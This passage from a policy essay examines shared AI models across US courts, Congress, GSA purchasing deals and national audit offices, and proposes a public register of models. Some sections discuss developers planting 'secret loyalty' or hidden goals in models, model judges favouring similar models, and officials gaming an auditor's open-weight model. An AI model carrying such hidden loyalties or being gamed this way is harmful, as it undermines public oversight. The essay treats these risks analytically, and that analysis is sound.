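| CoCounsel (Thomson Reuters) | 20.6 | 8.1 |
| Copilot (Microsoft) | 15.2 | 2.7 |
| Gemini (Google) | 15.2 | 2.7 |
| Protégé or Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 8.1 | 1.8 |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 0.9 | 0 |

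The judges mostly used AI for legal research. Only two said they used it to make decisions, and five said they used it to inform decisions. These answers are rough, since fifteen judges who said they didn't use AI in their work had reported earlier in the survey that they used one of the tools. Some judges also didn't know what their law clerks did with AI.

If judges choose their tools independently, there is less than a 2 percent chance that two judges picked at random both use Westlaw's AI at least weekly. One in five judges bans AI in chambers. So a shared model probably explains few of the mistakes federal judges have in common today, though it could explain many if use grows.

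The names in the table also don't show which models the judges rely on. Casetext launched CoCounsel in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-4, and Thomson Reuters bought Casetext later that year. Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis have since said they use models from several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic. A judge who chooses CoCounsel over ChatGPT may therefore still get answers from an OpenAI model, and two judges using CoCounsel for different tasks may be using different models.

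Legal products also search their companies' own databases of cases, which makes invented cases less likely. One judge's clerk asked an unidentified AI tool to write a legal memo, and ten of the eleven cases it cited were fake. But Jaitley and colleagues point out that it is harder to prevent a tool from misdescribing what a real case decided. That mistake is also more dangerous for two courts to share, because anyone can discover a fake case by looking it up.

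### Congress and newsrooms

House staff may use Copilot, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, while Senate staff may use all of these except Claude, according to The Spokesman-Review's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that members and staff use AI for tasks such as drafting amendments and preparing hearing questions. The hearing questions matter most here because if every office on a committee asks the same model what to ask an official, they may all leave out the same question.

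House spending on AI tools looks heavily concentrated on ChatGPT. POPVOX, a civic technology company, found about $157,000 of identifiable spending between January 2025 and March 2026, 72 percent of it on ChatGPT. *Congress spends 88% of its AI budget on ChatGPT* (Stan, 2026) reports a higher share, from a CNBC analysis of the year to March 2026. The difference seems to come mostly from what counts as an AI tool. POPVOX included Otter.ai and Descript, which people mainly use to transcribe and edit recordings. ChatGPT accounts for 89 percent of the spending POPVOX found on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok.

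But both counts omit what may be the largest purchase. POPVOX notes that the House is distributing roughly 6,000 Copilot licences, yet no payment in its data names Copilot. Even at $5 a month each, those licences would cost $360,000 a year, more than twice all the spending POPVOX identified. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models and has since added Anthropic's to some versions, so including it could make Congress's AI use look more varied by product but not by model.

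The records also leave out free accounts and most Senate spending. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, Representative Luna told The Washington Post that she prefers Grok and her staffer prefers Claude. Grok isn't among the four chatbots the House has approved, and POPVOX found only one payment for it, of $300.

According to Quartz (2026), the records of 44 Democratic and 27 Republican offices show ChatGPT purchases. Rival parties tend to look for different things, which helps them check power. Using the same tool could weaken that advantage, though nobody has measured the effect. The advantage could also survive, because Democrats and Republicans will ask the tool different questions and have different reasons to distrust its answers.

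Much less is public about newsrooms, which don't have to publish what they buy. Semafor reported in February 2025 that the New York Times had cleared its staff to use AI products from Google and Amazon and, with legal approval, OpenAI's programming interface. The list doesn't show which of these tools the paper's investigative reporters use, if any.

### One set of purchasing agreements for three branches

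In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), the executive branch's central purchasing agency, negotiated very low prices for three AI products. Federal agencies could get ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency (GSA, 2025). GSA offered Claude at the same price and explicitly included the legislature and the courts (GSA, 2025). Google's Gemini cost 47 cents per agency, and that deal now runs to February 2027, according to FedScoop's *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

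These agreements gave a regulator and the office that audits it a choice of three suppliers, so the two could easily have chosen different ones. But if four or more offices each choose one of the three, at least two must share a supplier. The prices may also discourage offices from looking for less common models, because running an open-weight model on their own computers costs far more than a dollar.

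The newer agreements charge for use. The ChatGPT agreement charges half the normal rate from October 2026 to the end of 2028, and GSA (2026) has opened it to all three branches and to state, local and tribal governments. The Claude agreement offers the same groups a 40 percent discount, according to MeriTalk's *GSA Expands Claude OneGov Deal With 40% Token-Usage Discount*. An office that built its work around a nearly free tool now has to pay more or change how it works. FedScoop's *GSA official on OneGov AI deals* reports that a GSA official had warned that prices would "eventually increase".

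Institutions can also lose a supplier for reasons other than price. On February 27, 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. GSA removed the company from its purchasing schedule, and an official said the Claude agreement was over, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now* (2026). That agreement covered Congress and the courts as well as the executive branch. A federal court paused the order on March 26, and GSA (2026) then restored Anthropic's products.

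Offices with their own contracts may not have been affected. But the episode shows that a congressional auditor can be financially independent under the IEEE 1012 standard and still buy its main tool through an agreement that the branch it audits can end.

### Auditors with national models

From 2027, auditors at Bulgaria's National Audit Office will use an assistant based on BgGPT, a Bulgarian language model, to check whether public contracts followed the law, according to Taralej's *AI влиза в проверките на обществените поръчки на Сметната палата* (2026). The office developed the assistant with INSAIT, an AI institute at Sofia University. The assistant collects public data from the national procurement system, compares versions of documents, and suggests referenced answers to audit questions. Auditors then check the data and decide whether anyone broke the law.

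The audit office expects the assistant to halve the time needed for each contract, which now ranges from two days to more than a week. The office will keep audit documents and conclusions on a system with no internet connection. If the model runs there too, no foreign supplier could withdraw or change it. The office would still depend on INSAIT, which belongs to a state university, to improve the model.

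BgGPT is less independent of other models than its name suggests. INSAIT built the versions it released in 2024 on other developers' open-weight models, first one from the French company Mistral and then Google's Gemma 2. Taralej doesn't say which version the auditors will use. If it is based on Gemma, the audit office could share blind spots with a ministry that uses Gemini, because Google developed both families from the same research. Further training on Bulgarian text has probably changed some of the model's mistakes, but the experiments on tuned models give no reason to assume it has removed the inherited ones.

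The assistant's reliance on the procurement system may be a bigger problem, because even an entirely Bulgarian model would read the same false entries as everyone else.

India's Comptroller and Auditor General is also building a language model, which its head, K Sanjay Murthy, calls "sovereign". According to PTI's *CAG Develops AI Tool To Spot Fraud, Cartels In Government Contracts*, the model will help officers identify risks, plan audits and share what the institution knows. PTI doesn't name a base model. "Sovereign" could mean that India trained the model from scratch, or only that the government controls the computers and data. Training from scratch would do far more for error independence.

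Murthy's offices produce 20,000 to 25,000 inspection reports a year. A model trained on them could catch issues that a general model would miss, but it could also learn any habits the inspectors share. It would also give many separate audit offices the same tool. The plan's other methods may add variety. Murthy wants to search bids for signs of a cartel, such as companies taking turns to win, and to map links between suppliers. Software that counts wins and compares prices is likely to fail on different cases from a language model reading reports.

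### Who tests the models

An office can make its mistakes less similar to other offices' and still use a model that someone has deliberately biased. Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, are most concerned about secret loyalty, where a developer trains a model to favour one person or group whenever it can. Such a model might leave out evidence against an official when it summarises a file.

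They argue that US executive agencies have good reason to look for loyalty to a company or a foreign government, but not for loyalty to the executive branch. Yet they say every institution now positioned to test frontier models belongs to that branch. The branch also has considerable leverage over the developers. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with four of them, and other departments control export licences and antitrust cases. A company might bias its model without being asked, to please a customer.

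Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to set up a technical team outside the executive branch, in an existing congressional agency or in a revived Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technology until 1995. The team would test both the models the government uses and the commercial versions they are based on, and report to Congress and, where possible, the public.

Dillingham and colleagues seem right about incentives, but they somewhat overstate the executive's monopoly on testing. Britain's AI Security Institute and private research groups also test frontier models, though none of them answers to Congress. There is no evidence that any developer has built loyalty to the executive into its models, and Dillingham and colleagues don't claim that one has.

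The evaluator would need more access to a model than a subscription gives. In one experiment, researchers hid a goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. The teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, and the team that could only question the model failed. Open weights would therefore give the evaluator only part of what it needs, and Congress would have to give it a legal right to the rest.

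An evaluator that answers to Congress is subject to pressure from whichever party controls Congress. When that party also holds the White House, the evaluator may have little more freedom than an executive agency. If every check relied on the evaluator's approval, a single loyalty it failed to detect in a model would affect all of them. Publishing the test methods and letting outside researchers repeat the tests would reduce both risks.

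### Help from a supplier to both sides

Overseers need more technical capacity. McDaniel (2026) reports in *As Congress confronts AI, Senate lawmakers are shut off* that Senate offices have chatbots but are not authorised to use more advanced AI tools. FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* reports that staff elsewhere in government can get GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable released model, under the new ChatGPT agreement. The Senate is also eligible for that agreement, so part of the gap comes from its own rules. Training also depends on suppliers. Wilson (2026), of the nonprofit POPVOX Foundation, told a House committee that Microsoft delivers the House's Copilot training and that staff still feel unsure what they are allowed to do.

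OpenAI's $5 million programme, announced in August 2026, addresses this shortage for bodies that oversee national security. OpenAI also plans to test tools that let reviewers examine the records behind a government decision, including what officials asked an AI system, what it answered and which other software it used. These tools could be very useful, because a reviewer who sees only the final memo can't tell whether an official ignored a warning or the model never gave one.

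OpenAI is well placed to build such tools because it knows how its own systems record their work, but it also sells those systems to the agencies under review. It says more than 1 million government employees have access to ChatGPT. A reviewer who uses one OpenAI model to judge another's work may miss mistakes, because Goel and colleagues found that models give higher marks to models whose errors resemble their own. The reviewer may also hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses the company paying for the review's software.

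OpenAI's promises about control of findings and compatibility with other models partly address this. But only authorised officials will see the findings, so a newspaper or outside researcher could not easily check whether the tools had missed something. The credits also encourage reviewers to use OpenAI's models even where another model would work.

An oversight body could get most of the benefit and avoid much of the risk by using OpenAI's help to retrieve and organise records, then having people or another developer's model judge them. It would also need enough money of its own to continue when the credits run out.

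### What these records leave out

An office can have an AI tool without relying on it. The GSA official said the agreements had made AI available to about 3.4 million people, but that figure doesn't show how many of them used it. Each agency paid $1, so the price didn't show how much it used AI either. The new agreements should produce better evidence of use, because an office's bill will depend on how much text it processes.

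Two offices can use the same model heavily and still make mostly independent errors if they use it for different cases. Suppose each lets the model decide a fifth of its cases, and the model misses 10 percent of misuse. If the offices choose those cases independently, the model decides for both in 4 percent of cases, and they share its mistakes in 0.4 percent. If both use it for the same fifth, perhaps because those files are too long to read, they share its mistakes in 2 percent. Purchasing records don't show whether the offices use the model for the same cases.

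A supplier's name also reveals little about which model is in use. ChatGPT has run on many models since 2022. Joanna Bryson, an AI ethicist whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, worries that sudden model changes could alter decisions in institutions that rely on the models.

### A register of models and versions

Outsiders can't currently look any of this up for Congress. Wilson told FedScoop that neither chamber publishes a list of approved AI tools or explains how a tool gets approved, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. Executive agencies already publish inventories of their AI systems, so a register for all the checks would extend an existing practice. To support a test of shared mistakes, each entry would need to record:

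- the exact model and version, its base model as far as anyone can trace it, and the dates on which the office used it
- the task, the share of cases on which the office used it, and the records the model could consult
- whether staff reached their own view before or after seeing its answer

Researchers could then give planted errors to pairs of offices that share a model and to pairs that don't. If every office misses 10 percent of 1,000 errors, a pair whose mistakes correlate at 0.4 will both miss about 46 of them, compared with 19 for a pair at 0.1. Chance would rarely produce a difference this large. Offices that share a model may also share other things, such as a type of work, so the comparison alone wouldn't prove that the model caused the difference.

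The dates of model updates would help researchers find the cause of shared mistakes. When a supplier updates a hosted model, every office using it changes at about the same time, while an office that runs a frozen version does not. If shared mistakes suddenly rise only in the first group, the update is the likely cause. Researchers would need test results from before the update, so offices would have to repeat the tests regularly.

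A dishonest official could also use a public register to find out which model the auditor uses. If the model were open-weight, the official could download it and rewrite an invoice until it passed. The public version could name only base models and suppliers, after a delay of a year or so, while a body outside the executive branch kept the full details.
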